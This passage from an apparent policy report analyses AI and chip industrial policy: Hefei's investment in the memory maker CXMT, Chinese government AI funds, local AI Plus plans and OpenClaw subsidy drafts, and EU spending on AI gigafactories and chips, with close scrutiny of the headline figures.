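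CXMT's founder, Zhu Yiming, had already built GigaDevice, a successful company that designs another type of memory chip. Zhu left the top job there in 2018 to run CXMT and took no salary until it made a profit. In 2019 CXMT acquired patents and technical documents from Qimonda, a German memory maker that had collapsed in the financial crisis, and released its first product, a mainstream DRAM chip. Zhang (2026) tells this history in *Patient Capital Pays Off*, published in the state magazine *Beijing Review*.

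CXMT took much longer to become profitable. DRAM prices fell by about half between early 2022 and early 2023, and the company lost 16.3 billion yuan in 2023 and 7.1 billion in 2024. *IPO, innovation and industry* (Xinhua, 2026) puts its accumulated losses at 36.65 billion yuan by the end of 2025. Then the AI boom caused a shortage of memory chips, and CXMT expected a net profit of at least 131 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026, according to *CXMT eyes nearly US$20 billion profit as AI-driven DRAM shortages fuel earnings* (Li, 2026). That is more than three times its total losses over its first decade.

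CXMT listed in Shanghai on 27 July 2026. It sold shares at 8.66 yuan each, which valued it at $85 billion, according to *China's CXMT valued at US$85 billion in record Shanghai IPO* (Liu, 2026). The shares closed at 49 yuan on the first day, making CXMT worth more than 3.2 trillion yuan. Companies owned by Hefei held over 35 per cent of CXMT, and analysts put their paper gain at more than 1 trillion yuan.

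The size of that gain depends on when the stake is valued. At the offer price, a 35 per cent stake was worth about 200 billion yuan, and by the evening it was worth 1.1 trillion. Hefei could not sell a third of the company without driving the price down. China Money Network's *Chinese Province Sees $248 Billion Windfall from CXMT Listing* (2026) values a 40 per cent stake held by Anhui entities at 1.3 trillion yuan, or about 192 billion US dollars. The 248 billion in the title appears to be in Singapore dollars, since the story came from a Singaporean newspaper.

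The factories are stronger evidence of success than the share price. CXMT runs three in Hefei and Beijing and is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. More than 500 chip companies now operate in Hefei, and the industry's output there rose from 18 billion yuan in 2016 to over 150 billion in 2025, Xinhua reports. Some of that increase came from higher prices rather than higher volume. Nexchip, another Hefei chipmaker, is spending 35.5 billion yuan on a fourth phase due to start production at the end of 2026, according to Xinhua's Korean service.

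### What separated them

A larger existing industry does not explain the difference. Wuhan is home to "China's Optics Valley", a large cluster of optical and electronics companies, and to Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), the country's leading maker of flash memory, which stores data when the power is off. YMTC filed for its own stock-market listing in May 2026. DIGITIMES's *YMTC Holdings exits XMC as state-backed Optics Valley investor takes control* (2026) reports that a state-backed investor from Optics Valley is taking control of XMC, another Wuhan chipmaker still in business. Wuhan produced both one of China's best-known chip failures and one of its main successes, so it would be fairer to compare Hefei with Dongxihu district than with Wuhan as a whole.

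Officials in Hefei may have known more about the industry than those in Wuhan. According to China Daily, Wang Houliang, who has a doctorate from Tsinghua University, became deputy head in 2000 of the development zone where CXMT later started. He held senior posts in the city and provincial governments and joined CXMT as an executive in 2020. Wang attributes Hefei's success to its deep understanding of such industries, though as a former CXMT executive he is not a neutral source. The Wuhan district relied on Chiang, an expert whom HSMC itself had hired.

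Paying in stages probably helped. Hefei began with one phase of its project, and CXMT had a product on sale in 2019, so later investors could inspect a working factory. But Hefei was not more cautious with money, since it paid for most of the first phase itself. A rule requiring private investors to match every public yuan would have stopped CXMT at the start.

The easiest difference for an official to check in advance was between the companies themselves. Zhu had built a chip company before, and CXMT acquired existing technology and began with a mainstream product. HSMC's founders had no comparable record, and they promised one of the industry's hardest products without having the money to make it.

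Luck also mattered a great deal. Yuan Shuai of the China City Development Academy told Zhang that Hefei's most important decision was to stay invested when the outlook was worst. If memory prices had remained low, that decision would now look stubborn. *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026) cites figures from the research firm Counterpoint showing that worldwide DRAM revenue rose by 369 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Shipments grew by only about 4 per cent, so almost all of the increase came from higher prices.

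CXMT's quarterly revenue rose 613 per cent to 118.7 billion yuan, outpacing its market. If it had grown only as fast as the market, its revenue would have been about 78 billion. The other 40 billion came from an increase in its market share from 5 to 9 per cent. Management credits higher prices, added capacity and a faster start-up at its plants (Zhang 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings as homegrown computing push gains*). Hefei's patient investment therefore helped to create production capacity, and the shortage made that capacity very profitable.

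### Did private investors follow the state?

Two cities are too few to show whether public investment usually works. Beraja and colleagues studied it across China, using two databases of investment deals and the country's company registration records. Government funds send 73 per cent of their money through other funds, so the researchers followed shareholdings through up to four layers until they reached a company that made goods or provided services. This let them trace more than 90 per cent of the money.

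They identified AI firms by searching the business descriptions in 80 million registration records for terms such as machine learning, robotics and automation. They found 1.4 million firms, of which 9,623 had received a total of $184 billion from government funds since 2000. This count is generous, because a search for "automation" will include many companies that few people would call AI firms.

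Private funds clustered in rich coastal provinces, while government funds were spread much more evenly. Government funds also backed less proven companies. At the time of investment, privately backed AI firms had produced, on average, three times as much software as government-backed ones. By the end of 2023, output at the government-backed firms had grown by around 500 per cent, more than at the privately backed ones. Beraja and colleagues see this as evidence against the view that government funds mainly waste money or reward friends.

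Part of the difference in growth may come from the publicly backed firms' low starting point. A firm that goes from 2 software products to 12 grows by 500 per cent and adds 10 products, while one that goes from 6 to 30 grows by only 400 per cent but adds 24. The privately backed firms stayed ahead in total output. Like patent counts, counts of software products are also a poor measure of quality.

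The study found that about 71 per cent of the AI firms that received both government and private investment got the government money first. Private investment was more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in the firm directly than when it had invested through another fund. The effect was strongest for firms that had produced little software. Private investors may have taken the government's choice as a sign that the firm was promising, or that officials would support it.

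The 71 per cent covers only firms that received both government and private money, which were 4,115 of the 9,623 government-backed AI firms. If it holds for all 4,115, government funds came first in about 2,900 cases. Another 5,500 firms had government money alone, so private investors followed in roughly a third of the firms that government funded first. Some of these investors would probably have invested anyway, and the study cannot rule this out.

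The researchers acknowledge that the databases also over-represent prominent and successful deals, although they used registration records to fill gaps. They say more evidence is needed on whether the innovation justifies the cost. The data end in 2023, and a signal to private investors is less useful if there are fewer of them, as Xu Qing expects.

### Failures as the price of finding winners

Nobody knew in 2016 which Chinese memory or logic chipmaker would succeed. If many cities each back a different company, most may fail, but one large success can pay for all the failures. Taken at face value, Hefei's paper gain of 1 trillion yuan would cover the 200 million that Dongxihu put into HSMC shares 5,000 times over, but it would cover fewer than eight failures if each had really cost 128 billion. Whether one success can pay for the failures therefore depends heavily on what failed projects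 actually cost, which cannot be determined from announcements.

It also depends on what people learn from a failure. A company that builds a factory and cannot make good chips shows that its approach does not work, and its engineers can use what they learned in other jobs. HSMC collapsed before reaching that stage, which showed only that the district had not required proof of the owner's funds. A few phone calls could have established that. A second plant making the same product is also a poor experiment if it uses the same methods and competes for the same engineers.

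Hefei is a biased example, because people began to write about the "Hefei model" after its investments had paid off. Drawing lessons only from successes is called survivorship bias. Suppose 50 cities each back a chipmaker with a one-in-20 chance of success, and none of the cities has any skill. The chance that at least one will succeed is more than 90%, and people will then study that city's methods.

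Hefei's successes in displays, cars and memory make pure luck a less likely explanation, but how much less likely depends on how many investments the city made. If each investment had a one-in-ten chance of success, three winners from 30 would be expected, while three from five would be remarkable. The 220 billion yuan total does not settle the question, because the usual accounts of the model list the winners and omit the investments that the city wrote off. Earlier successes also helped later ones, since a city that has made money on one company can wait longer for the next to succeed.

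Other cities also profited from CXMT without building their own memory factory. State-owned investors from Chongqing, Guangzhou and Ningbo bought shares in it and gained from its listing, according to China Daily. However, these cities did not get the factory, its jobs or its tax payments.

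## China's AI Plus initiative in cities, development zones and firms

Chips and computing centres add little to a country's AI capacity unless people use them. In August 2025 the State Council issued AI Plus, an initiative to spread AI through the economy and public services. Its main numerical targets are for AI adoption, whereas the 2017 plan set targets for the size of the AI industry.

### What the State Council asked for

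The State Council (2025) named six fields for AI: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. An agent is a program that carries out tasks for its user, such as sorting files or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. The smart devices include connected cars, robots, wearables, and phones and computers with AI functions.

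The document does not define "penetration", and the reported figure depends heavily on the definition. Suppose that in a city of 1 million adults, 800,000 own a phone with a built-in AI assistant and 300,000 used the assistant last month. The city also has 10,000 companies, 500 of which have an agent doing regular work. An official could report penetration of 80, 30 or 5 per cent, and only the first figure would meet the 2027 target of 70 per cent. Because people replace their phones every few years anyway, a city that counts phone ownership could reach the target without doing much.

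The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is to coordinate the work, and all regions and departments are to adapt it to local conditions. The document sets no provincial quotas and specifies no funding amount. Its suggested measures for cities include buying AI products and opening up "application scenarios", which are real settings, such as hospitals or waterworks, where companies can try out products. The document also calls for more tolerance of failed trials and better control of the risks when state-owned capital is invested in AI.

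Local governments had used the "AI+" label for years before it reached the national government's annual work report in 2024. Jamestown Foundation's *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* traces it to a 2016 central plan that attached AI to the earlier "Internet Plus" policy. In 2019 Shanghai opened a pilot zone for AI in manufacturing, transport and other fields, and in 2020 Beijing's city government promised work on "AI+health" and "AI+government affairs". Ministries acted quickly after the State Council issued its document. In the first week of September 2025, the National Energy Administration and the NDRC published a plan for AI in energy, which aims for a "world-leading level" by 2030, and the industry ministry announced that it would write one for manufacturing. A city that had been running "AI+" projects since 2019 could present them as its response to the central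 government, much as provinces rebranded their older plans in 2017.

### Xi's question and the planners' warning

In July 2025, six weeks before the document appeared, Xi Jinping complained at a conference on urban work that local governments kept proposing the same projects. He listed AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, and asked, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" The Party newspaper *People's Daily* put the question on its front page, and Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) describes it as a sign of growing concern about falling prices at home and trade tensions abroad.

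Chinese experts had similar worries. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, quotes Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who saw no need for every province and city to duplicate the work and feared that doing so would cause overcapacity and bad debts. The economist Pan Helin, who advises the industry ministry, warned of the same outcome if local governments blindly supported emerging industries with tax breaks or direct investment. Wang Yong of Peking University said that some local governments consider it backward to keep developing traditional industries.

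Three days after the State Council published AI Plus, NDRC official Zhang Kailin told reporters the government would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition", Fortune reported. Zhang said provinces should build on their own resources and industries and complement one another rather than follow the crowd. Zhang did not say which part of the AI sector had too much investment.

The initiative and the warning are compatible in principle, since every city can use AI in its hospitals without trying to build an AI industry. But an official can show visitors an AI industrial park more easily than a hospital that reads scans faster. Beijing backed the warning with limits on new data centres, but neither Xi nor Zhang Kailin announced similar limits on AI parks or start-up subsidies.

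### AI in the new five-year plans

The local five-year plans for 2026–2030 came out after the warning. All 31 provincial plans mention AI and computing power, and 30 mention large AI models, according to a count Xinhua published in June 2026. Fewer plans mention semiconductors (25) and integrated circuits (21), probably because these industries are harder to enter.

Xinhua's article nevertheless argues that the provinces are dividing up the work. Guizhou wants to concentrate on computing, Anhui on chips for cars and AI, and Beijing on original research. One analyst described Beijing as the brain, the Yangtze delta around Shanghai as the trunk, and the central and western provinces as support. The claim is plausible because these roles match what the provinces already have, but a plan can name a speciality and still include everything else. Anhui's plan, for example, also sets a goal of more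 than 48 EFLOPS of computing power.

Copying can be hard to tell from specialisation, as in Guangxi. Fu writes that the region matters little to Chinese AI but that its Party secretary declared it "cannot be absent" from the field. Its five-year plan mentions AI 188 times, nearly five times the average for the other provinces. But the plan also calls for a centre for AI cooperation between China and South-East Asia, which fits the region's earlier efforts to find a market there.

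The usual figure for cities is that 119 of 293, or 41 per cent, name AI in their plans. Liu Xihe credits the 119 to the city research institute of Yicai, a business news group, and supplies the 293 as the number of prefecture-level cities in China. According to the Yicai editor Qin (2026), in *壹快评｜257座城市要搞低空经济，怎么看？*, the institute read 291 published plans, which also gives a share of 41 per cent.

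AI ranks only 14th on the institute's list. The "low-altitude economy", which covers drones and other aircraft that fly close to the ground, appears in 257 city plans, up from 23 in the previous round. Every province mentions AI but most cities are not counted as doing so, probably because the two counts measure different things. Qin describes the 257 as cities that included the low-altitude economy among their emerging or future industries. If the institute counted AI in the same way, about 170 cities did not plan an AI industry, though many of them may still have mentioned AI as a tool for their existing industries. That would be fairly close to what the NDRC asked for, but it would still leave 119 cities planning an AI industry, far more than are likely to become important centres.

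These lists also change quickly. The institute compared the old and new plans of 285 cities and found that the average city had dropped about eight industries and added about as many, replacing nearly half its list in five years. Qin attributes this to pressure on officials to follow Beijing's lead, since a city can show that it is following by naming a favoured industry in its plan. A mention in a five-year plan is therefore weaker evidence of capacity than a numerical target, which someone can check later.

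Shanghai has tried to prevent duplication among its own districts. Its industrial plan of August 2026 places AI mainly in Pudong and Xuhui, biomedicine in Pudong and Minhang, and chips in Pudong, Lingang and Jiading, according to *上海重构产业地图逻辑，市区协同布局万亿级赛道* (Jin, 2026). The central government could in theory assign industries to provinces in the same way, but AI Plus lets the provinces choose. *多地发布“十五五”专项规划 重点发力“人工智能+”行动* (Kou, 2026) reported that experts were still advising cities to specialise in September 2026.

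### Six subsidy drafts in about a week

In March 2026 local governments had a chance to respond within days to a new AI product, OpenClaw. It is a free, open-source framework, created by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, for building AI agents that can operate a user's computer. Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments* reports that a content director at a Chinese technology company asked an OpenClaw agent, on the way home from work, to find a way to make money from online articles, and came home to a ten-page manual.

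On 6 March, hundreds of developers in Shenzhen reportedly queued to try OpenClaw. Local officials were particularly interested in "one-person companies", whose founders use agents instead of hiring staff. According to Jiemian News' *Chinese cities race to attract AI startups amid OpenClaw boom*, unemployment was a worry, and the central government's annual work report had just called for a new "intelligent economy" for the first time.

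Longgang, the Shenzhen district where Huawei is based, published ten draft measures on 7 March, and the Wuxi High-tech Zone followed on 9 March, according to Caixin's *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI-Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw* (2026). Hefei's high-tech zone proposed 15 measures on 10 March. Changshu, a small city in Jiangsu, proposed 13, and the districts of Xiaoshan in Hangzhou and Qixia in Nanjing joined soon afterwards. All six offered free installation, help with computing costs and programmes for one-person companies, according to *China's OpenClaw push* by the consultant Cheng (2026). Qingdao designated 16 industrial parks for one-person companies.

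The table compares three of the drafts, using details from *China's Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity* (Cheng, Jiemian News and Zhang).

| Place | Highest cap (yuan) | What it covers | Other offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longgang | 10 million | Investment in a company's shares | 40 per cent of the cost of an OpenClaw project, up to 2 million a year; three months of free computing for new one-person companies |
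| Wuxi High-tech Zone | 5 million | Breakthroughs in core technologies such as intelligent robots | Up to 300,000 a year for a one-person company; up to three years without rent |
| Hefei High-tech Zone | 10 million | Computing vouchers, data subsidies and equity support | Tests of agents in healthcare, manufacturing and city services |

These figures are maximums, and most recipients would get much less. Under Longgang's 40 per cent rule, a company that spends 200,000 yuan on an OpenClaw project could claim 80,000. It would have to spend 5 million to reach the cap of 2 million, which is a lot for a project built on free software. Longgang's 10 million is an investment that the district might recover or profit from. Part of Hefei's 10 million comes as computing vouchers, which may cost the city little if companies use them at a public computing centre that would otherwise be idle.

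The caps also apply to each recipient, so they don't show how much a district expected to spend in total. Longgang's subsidy would cost 200 million yuan a year if 100 companies reached the cap, but 800,000 if ten companies claimed 80,000 each. Neither Zhang nor Cheng gives a total budget or any sum paid. When Zhang wrote, the Longgang and Wuxi measures were still drafts open for public comment. The final terms and payments could have differed greatly from the headlines, so the drafts show what local governments proposed in March but not what was later paid or used.

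Some support arrived quickly because a company provided it. On 14 March Longgang held an "OpenClaw conference" with Moonshot AI, whose engineers installed OpenClaw for free and handed out trial access to Kimi Claw, Moonshot's own version. The event was also a way for Moonshot to find customers.

An official in an eastern province told Nikkei Asia anonymously that she thought many places were "simply following the trend", and that officials who did not talk about AI all the time might seem to be falling behind. Her city had set up an AI task force with nine working groups and was preparing its own OpenClaw measures, although even the province as a whole had little basis for an AI industry. This is only one official's account, but it fits how quickly the six drafts appeared and how similar they were.

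Cheng reads the drafts as a sign that districts, which used to compete for companies and jobs, are beginning to compete over the number of running agents and the computing power these consume. The drafts support this only in part. Free offices, housing and cash for graduates are familiar ways of attracting firms and people. Longgang's 40 per cent subsidy depends on what a company invests, whether or not its agent does anything useful afterwards.

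### Security warnings from the centre

Central agencies were warning about OpenClaw while districts were offering to install it. China's National Vulnerability Database pointed to cybersecurity risks in badly configured installations. The national internet emergency centre and other bodies also published a guide to using the software safely, according to DoNews' *openclaw*, a page of headlines. The abilities that make an agent useful, such as opening files and sending messages, also make it dangerous if an attacker gains control of it.

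Gao Wen, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, acknowledged that tools like OpenClaw had made it easier to start a business, but wanted the platforms that offer them to carry out security assessments. Tencent, Huawei, Moonshot and Z.ai released versions that use Chinese AI models and process data on domestic servers or on the user's own machine. This addresses the worry about data leaving the country, but does little to reduce the risk from an agent that has too much access to its user's computer.

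The warnings were not a ban, so a district could follow them and still pay subsidies. Free installation by trained engineers may even have prevented some mistakes. But the drafts rewarded speed and numbers, and a district rushing to install thousands of agents has less reason to check how each one is set up.

### After the craze

The OpenClaw rush resembled an earlier one over DeepSeek. In early 2025, after the company's models became famous, local governments raced to use them for drafting documents, analysing data and answering questions from the public. A year later, the official who spoke to Nikkei Asia said her government now mostly used ByteDance's Doubao, although it had earlier pushed DeepSeek "frantically", in Nikkei's words. Talk of DeepSeek had "quietly died down".

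Her office had switched to a product that its staff found more suitable, but it was still using AI, so the campaign had not necessarily failed. She said AI had made official documents easier to write. A count of DeepSeek installations in 2025 would have shown which governments had responded to the trend, but a survey of what their staff used a year later would be a better measure of adoption.

By August 2026 local governments had also begun offering subsidies for the "token economy", named after the units of text by which cloud companies often charge for AI models. Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, offered to cover up to half of a company's spending on running or improving AI models, capped at 1.5 million yuan a year, according to Chen (2026), in *South China's Guangdong launches first 'token loan'*. Companies that combine several models or types of computing power into a single service could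 receive up to 4 million yuan.

Haizhu's offer is closer to a subsidy for use than the OpenClaw drafts were, because a company must first spend money on computing. But a company could still abuse it by paying 3 million yuan for model time to a sister company that barely runs its machines. The district would refund 1.5 million yuan, and because the 3 million stays within the group, the two companies together would be 1.5 million better off. To catch this, Haizhu would need the invoice and records of what the models did and who owned the seller.

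### Firms under pressure to adopt AI

Companies have their own reasons to overstate their use of AI. The Jamestown Foundation expected entrepreneurs to attach "AI+" to more products once the State Council approved the label. Even before AI Plus, Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complained that people exaggerated isolated successes with AI and promised too much based on them.

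Subsidies can make this worthwhile. If a company adds an OpenClaw agent to a 1 million yuan software project it had already planned, and Longgang accepts the whole project, the company can claim 400,000 yuan. This is much like relabelling office costs as research, but it is harder to detect because calling an old chatbot an agent doesn't show up in the company's other expenses.

It is also hard to tell from a company's choice of chips what it was told to do. The AI Plus document supports the development of Chinese AI chips and software for them, but does not order companies to buy the chips. Other policies, such as the power discounts and the tacit orders to government-backed centres, push buyers towards Chinese chips. When AI Plus came out, Chinese companies were still aiming to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in the country's western deserts, according to a Bloomberg analysis cited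 by Fortune. A year later, Alibaba had more than 100,000 chips of its own design in its public cloud.

Liu Xihe says Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are moving towards their own chips mainly because computing power is scarce. Chips for running finished models are easier to design than chips for training them, and offer good value for money. A company that buys Chinese chips may therefore be following an instruction, taking advantage of a discount or buying the only chips it can get. Some of the largest companies also rent foreign computing power, so they would probably buy more advanced foreign chips if they could. Sales of Chinese chips measure how far companies have moved away from foreign suppliers, but not how many would have done so by choice.

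### Longgang as a buyer of AI

A local government can also spread AI by buying it. Longgang does this through public projects, which offer better evidence of use than its OpenClaw draft. Xinhua's *시나리오 개방으로 신기술 상용화까지...中 선전 룽강구, 정부 투자 효율 'UP'* (2026) reports that the district has used public projects since 2024 to test companies' new products. By October 2026, it had completed 381 projects with a total investment of 21.7 billion yuan, and 131 of them involved AI.

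Xinhua puts investment under the technology reform itself at 501 million yuan, about 2 per cent of the 21.7 billion total, so the total does not measure spending on AI. Much of the rest probably paid for facilities the district would have needed anyway. The article does not mention OpenClaw, but it is about public projects, so the omission is not evidence that the district dropped the subsidies.

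Some of the results are more informative than the totals. One waterworks that uses a system based on Harmony, Huawei's operating system, raised its daily capacity from 110,000 to 180,000 cubic metres without an expansion, and its electricity use fell by 5 per cent. Anyone with access to the meters could check these figures, although Xinhua does not separate the effect of AI from that of other improvements. The district also has 222 street-cleaning robots, which reportedly made the work 21 per cent more efficient, but the article does not explain how this was measured.

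A ceiling microphone that uses AI to filter out noise was first tried in a few schools in Longgang district and has spread to more than 200 schools across Shenzhen. Longgang had chosen the product and wanted to show that its reform worked, so it had an interest in the trial succeeding. Schools elsewhere in the city had less reason to take a microphone that didn't work, so its spread is some evidence that it works, unless the city government told them to adopt it. The evidence would be stronger if schools in other cities bought the microphone from their own budgets and replaced it with the same model when it broke.

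## The European Union: AI gigafactories, chip plants and the AI Act

The European Commission can set AI targets as easily as China's State Council can, but it lacks Beijing's control over officials' careers. The EU's plans for AI investment, computing power, chips and business use, and the enforcement of its AI law, have all depended on national governments and companies.

### The Coordinated Plan and its auditors

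The Coordinated Plan on AI, which the Commission and the member states agreed in 2018 and revised in 2021, called for €20 billion of public and private investment over 2018–2020 and €20 billion a year in the following decade. The Commission was to contribute €1.5 billion in the first period and €1 billion a year from 2021 to 2027. About 95 per cent of the yearly target from 2021 had to come from governments and companies that the Commission could not order to invest.

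The European Court of Auditors (2024), which checks how the EU manages its money, examined the plan in special report 08/2024. According to Pingen (2024), in *European Court of Auditors' Special Report on EU Efforts*, the audit assessed whether the Commission had coordinated the plans and related legal reforms effectively between 2018 and 2023, whether EU-funded measures had helped companies deploy AI and grow, and how the Commission had run AI research funding. The audit did not cover the AI Act.

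The European Court of Auditors found that coordination with the member states had only "limited effects", because the Commission lacked the powers and information to do more. The investment targets were vague and had not changed since 2018, and nobody had settled how much each state should contribute. The Commission also had no proper system for monitoring how the investments performed, and the court's summary of its report concludes that there was "no EU overview".

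Such an overview is hard to produce because most member states fund AI inside wider digital programmes, as the OECD found when it later surveyed all 27 for the Commission. Suppose a health ministry spends €50 million on new hospital records software, including a €4 million module that uses AI to flag urgent cases. The ministry could report €50 million of AI spending, €4 million or nothing. Although 24 member states had a national AI strategy by December 2024, only 12 had a dedicated budget for it.

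Even the EU's own spending on AI is disputed. Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) reports that the EU underspent on AI by €600 million because Horizon Europe, its main research programme, started late in 2021. The European Commission (2024) replied that it had mobilised more than €3 billion for AI in 2021 and 2022, well above the planned €1 billion a year. Both may be right, because the Commission counted money offered in calls for proposals, which researchers receive later. It also identified AI projects by tagging them across all of Horizon Europe, which probably includes many that use AI but are not mainly about it.

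The auditors wanted the Commission to agree an investment target with each member state. The Commission refused, arguing that national targets would fragment the effort and lead states to duplicate work in "popular" areas such as generative AI while neglecting others. It preferred a common target, which would encourage states to pool money for things none could afford alone, such as supercomputers. China's experience gives the Commission's argument some support, since the provinces' AI targets for 2020 added up to nearly three times the national one. But if investment falls short of a common target, no member state has missed a target of its own.

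The Commission also refused to tag AI spending across the whole EU budget. The EU institutions have agreed to track spending on climate, biodiversity and gender equality, but the Commission said adding AI would require new legal provisions and more paperwork for everyone who receives or distributes the money. Tagging would add work, but the Commission already tags AI spending in Horizon Europe, so it could at least publish comparable figures for the other grants it manages directly.

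National governments were not keen on extra reporting either. Through the Council of the EU, they accepted the need for measurable targets and indicators, provided that these did not burden member states or recipients of funding. They also wanted the Commission to revise the plan and put more effort into commercialising research results, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council wants more investment in AI*. The Commission, the Council and the auditors all agreed that the 2018 investment target no longer made sense as a benchmark.

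In September 2025 the Commission and the OECD published a method for estimating AI investment without relying on reports submitted by governments. They took economy-wide figures for spending on research, equipment, software and skills, and used patent and education statistics to estimate how much of each was due to AI. They estimated the total for 2023 at about €257 billion, within a range of €220 billion to €294 billion, according to the OECD.AI article *What gets measured gets managed*.

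On that measure, EU investment reached almost thirteen times the 2030 target, seven years early. This is largely because of how the measure defines investment. Skills make up 41 per cent of the total, or about €105 billion, and research and development only 13 per cent, or about €33 billion. The auditors cite estimates that in 2020 the EU trailed the United States in AI investment by just over €10 billion, a gap much smaller than the margin of uncertainty in the new total. The €257 billion figure may be useful for comparing countries that the OECD measures in the same way, but it provides almost no evidence on whether the Coordinated Plan caused anyone to invest, especially as private investors supplied 73 per cent of the total.

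### AI factories and gigafactories

The EU and its members have pooled money most successfully for computing power. They buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, and in 2024 they planned to spend €2.1 billion on new or upgraded machines for AI, along with related services and processors. They have set up 19 "AI factories" around these supercomputers to offer computing time and technical help to researchers and companies. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, describes them as a network of data centres from Finland to Spain that supplies the EU's current computing power. The number of AI factories is an imperfect guide to capacity, as the number of computing centres was in China, because EuroHPC chose some of the sites before buying their new AI machines.

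The planned gigafactories are much larger, and none exists yet. On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC invited companies to bid to build and run up to seven. Four would be medium-sized, with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each, and three would be large, with at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Together the seven would have at least 600,000 chips. Several news reports gave 100,000 as the minimum for every site, which would raise the minimum total to 700,000. The Commission wants the sites to be running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

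Xinhua reported that in November 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, still described the plan as seven gigafactories for about €30 billion. The table shows how much of that sum each party is supposed to pay, using figures from Open Future and from Stan (2026), *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*.

| Source of the money | Approximate sum (€ billion) | Status |
|---|---|---|
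| Current EU budget | 1 | Committed |
| Member states, matching the EU's contribution | 1 | Expected |
| Further EU and national money | 8 | The EU's part depends on its next long-term budget, from 2028 |
| Private investors | 20 | Expected |

The firm EU commitment is thus about 3 per cent of the headline figure. The Commission estimates that each gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), so €1 billion would cover at most a quarter of one. McNeil's report for the Associated Press nevertheless opened by saying that the EU "is offering 10 billion euros", which treats money from a budget that member states have yet to agree as if it were available.

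Portugal's bid shows how the national share works. According to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026), the country wants a gigafactory at Sines, a port with undersea cables and a good power supply, and offers up to €200 million for computing time, which EuroHPC would match. If four other states made the same offer, matching all five in full would use up the EU's €1 billion. Haeck's *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (2026) reported that Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain were also backing plans for the largest hubs. The call has room for only three large sites, so some of these governments will probably have to accept a smaller one or none.

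EuroHPC and the states will jointly buy computing time from the winners rather than pay for the buildings, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). This gives the builder a guaranteed customer but leaves it with most of the risk. Suppose a site with 100,000 chips sells time at €2 per card-hour. It has 876 million card-hours to sell each year. The €400 million from Portugal and EuroHPC would buy 200 million of them, less than a quarter of one year's supply. The operator would lose money unless it found other customers for the rest, year after year.

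That is a better safeguard against empty data centres than most Chinese cities had, because private investors who expect no customers are unlikely to put up €20 billion. But it doesn't guarantee that the chips will be used. EuroHPC could buy computing time and then struggle to find enough European researchers and start-ups that need it, and the operator would then report sales while the chips sat idle.

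The EU raised the number of sites to seven because companies had shown strong interest in an earlier, non-binding round, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. In October it moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no firm bids, as Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported. The lack of bids was a weak sign of low interest, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and companies rarely submit a bid worth billions early. In mid-November five firms, including Nokia and the telecoms operator Telia, announced a joint bid for a site in the Nordic and Baltic region, according to Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*. The head of the Luso-German chamber of commerce told Portuguese media that German investors were watching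 the Sines project but worried about bureaucracy.

The gigafactories are part of InvestAI, which von der Leyen launched in February 2025 with a target of €200 billion. *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?* (2026), an article by the think tank Open Future for the digital-rights network EDRi, explains that the figure mixes legally binding budgets, guarantees and hoped-for private investment. A group of more than 110 organisations had pledged €150 billion but did not disclose how much each would invest. A planned €50 billion facility had raised no private capital by July 2026.

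Guarantees are especially easy to misread because the EU promises to cover part of an investor's possible loss, then counts the investment it hopes will follow. In its 2024 package for AI start-ups, the Commission expected €100 million of support to bring in another €1 billion. The European Innovation Council, an EU fund for young technology companies, reports €3.50 of private money for every euro it has invested, which is more than the €2 the gigafactory plan assumes. But a start-up can raise a few million euros from a handful of investors, whereas a gigafactory needs billions before it opens. If the public side delivers only the EU's €1 billion and the matching €1 billion from the states, private investors would have to put in nine euros for each public one to reach €20 billion.

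Some companies have built data centres without waiting for the programme. The French AI developer Mistral already runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres on its Paris campus, McNeil reports. A count of the EU's official sites therefore misses some of Europe's real capacity. Totals based on announcements also include seven large sites that nobody has started to build.

### The chip target and Intel's factory in Magdeburg

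Stan notes that the gigafactories' chips will still come from America. In 2021 the Commission set a "Digital Decade" target for the EU to produce 20 per cent of the world's cutting-edge and sustainable chips, by value, by 2030. It proposed the Chips Act the following year to help meet that target. The European Court of Auditors judged in *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) that the Act was "very unlikely" to be enough, and the Commission forecast in July 2024 that the EU's share would be 11.7 per cent.

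The Commission's target was to double the EU's share from 10 per cent in 2020 to 20 per cent, but the two figures measured different things. The 10 per cent was the share of revenue across the whole chip industry earned by companies with headquarters in the EU. The 20 per cent was for production inside the EU of cutting-edge chips, which the Commission defined as those below 5 nanometres. In 2020 only one company in Taiwan and one in South Korea made chips even at 5 nanometres, and the EU could make nothing below 22 nanometres. National officials and chipmakers told the auditors that they regarded the 20 per cent as an aspiration.

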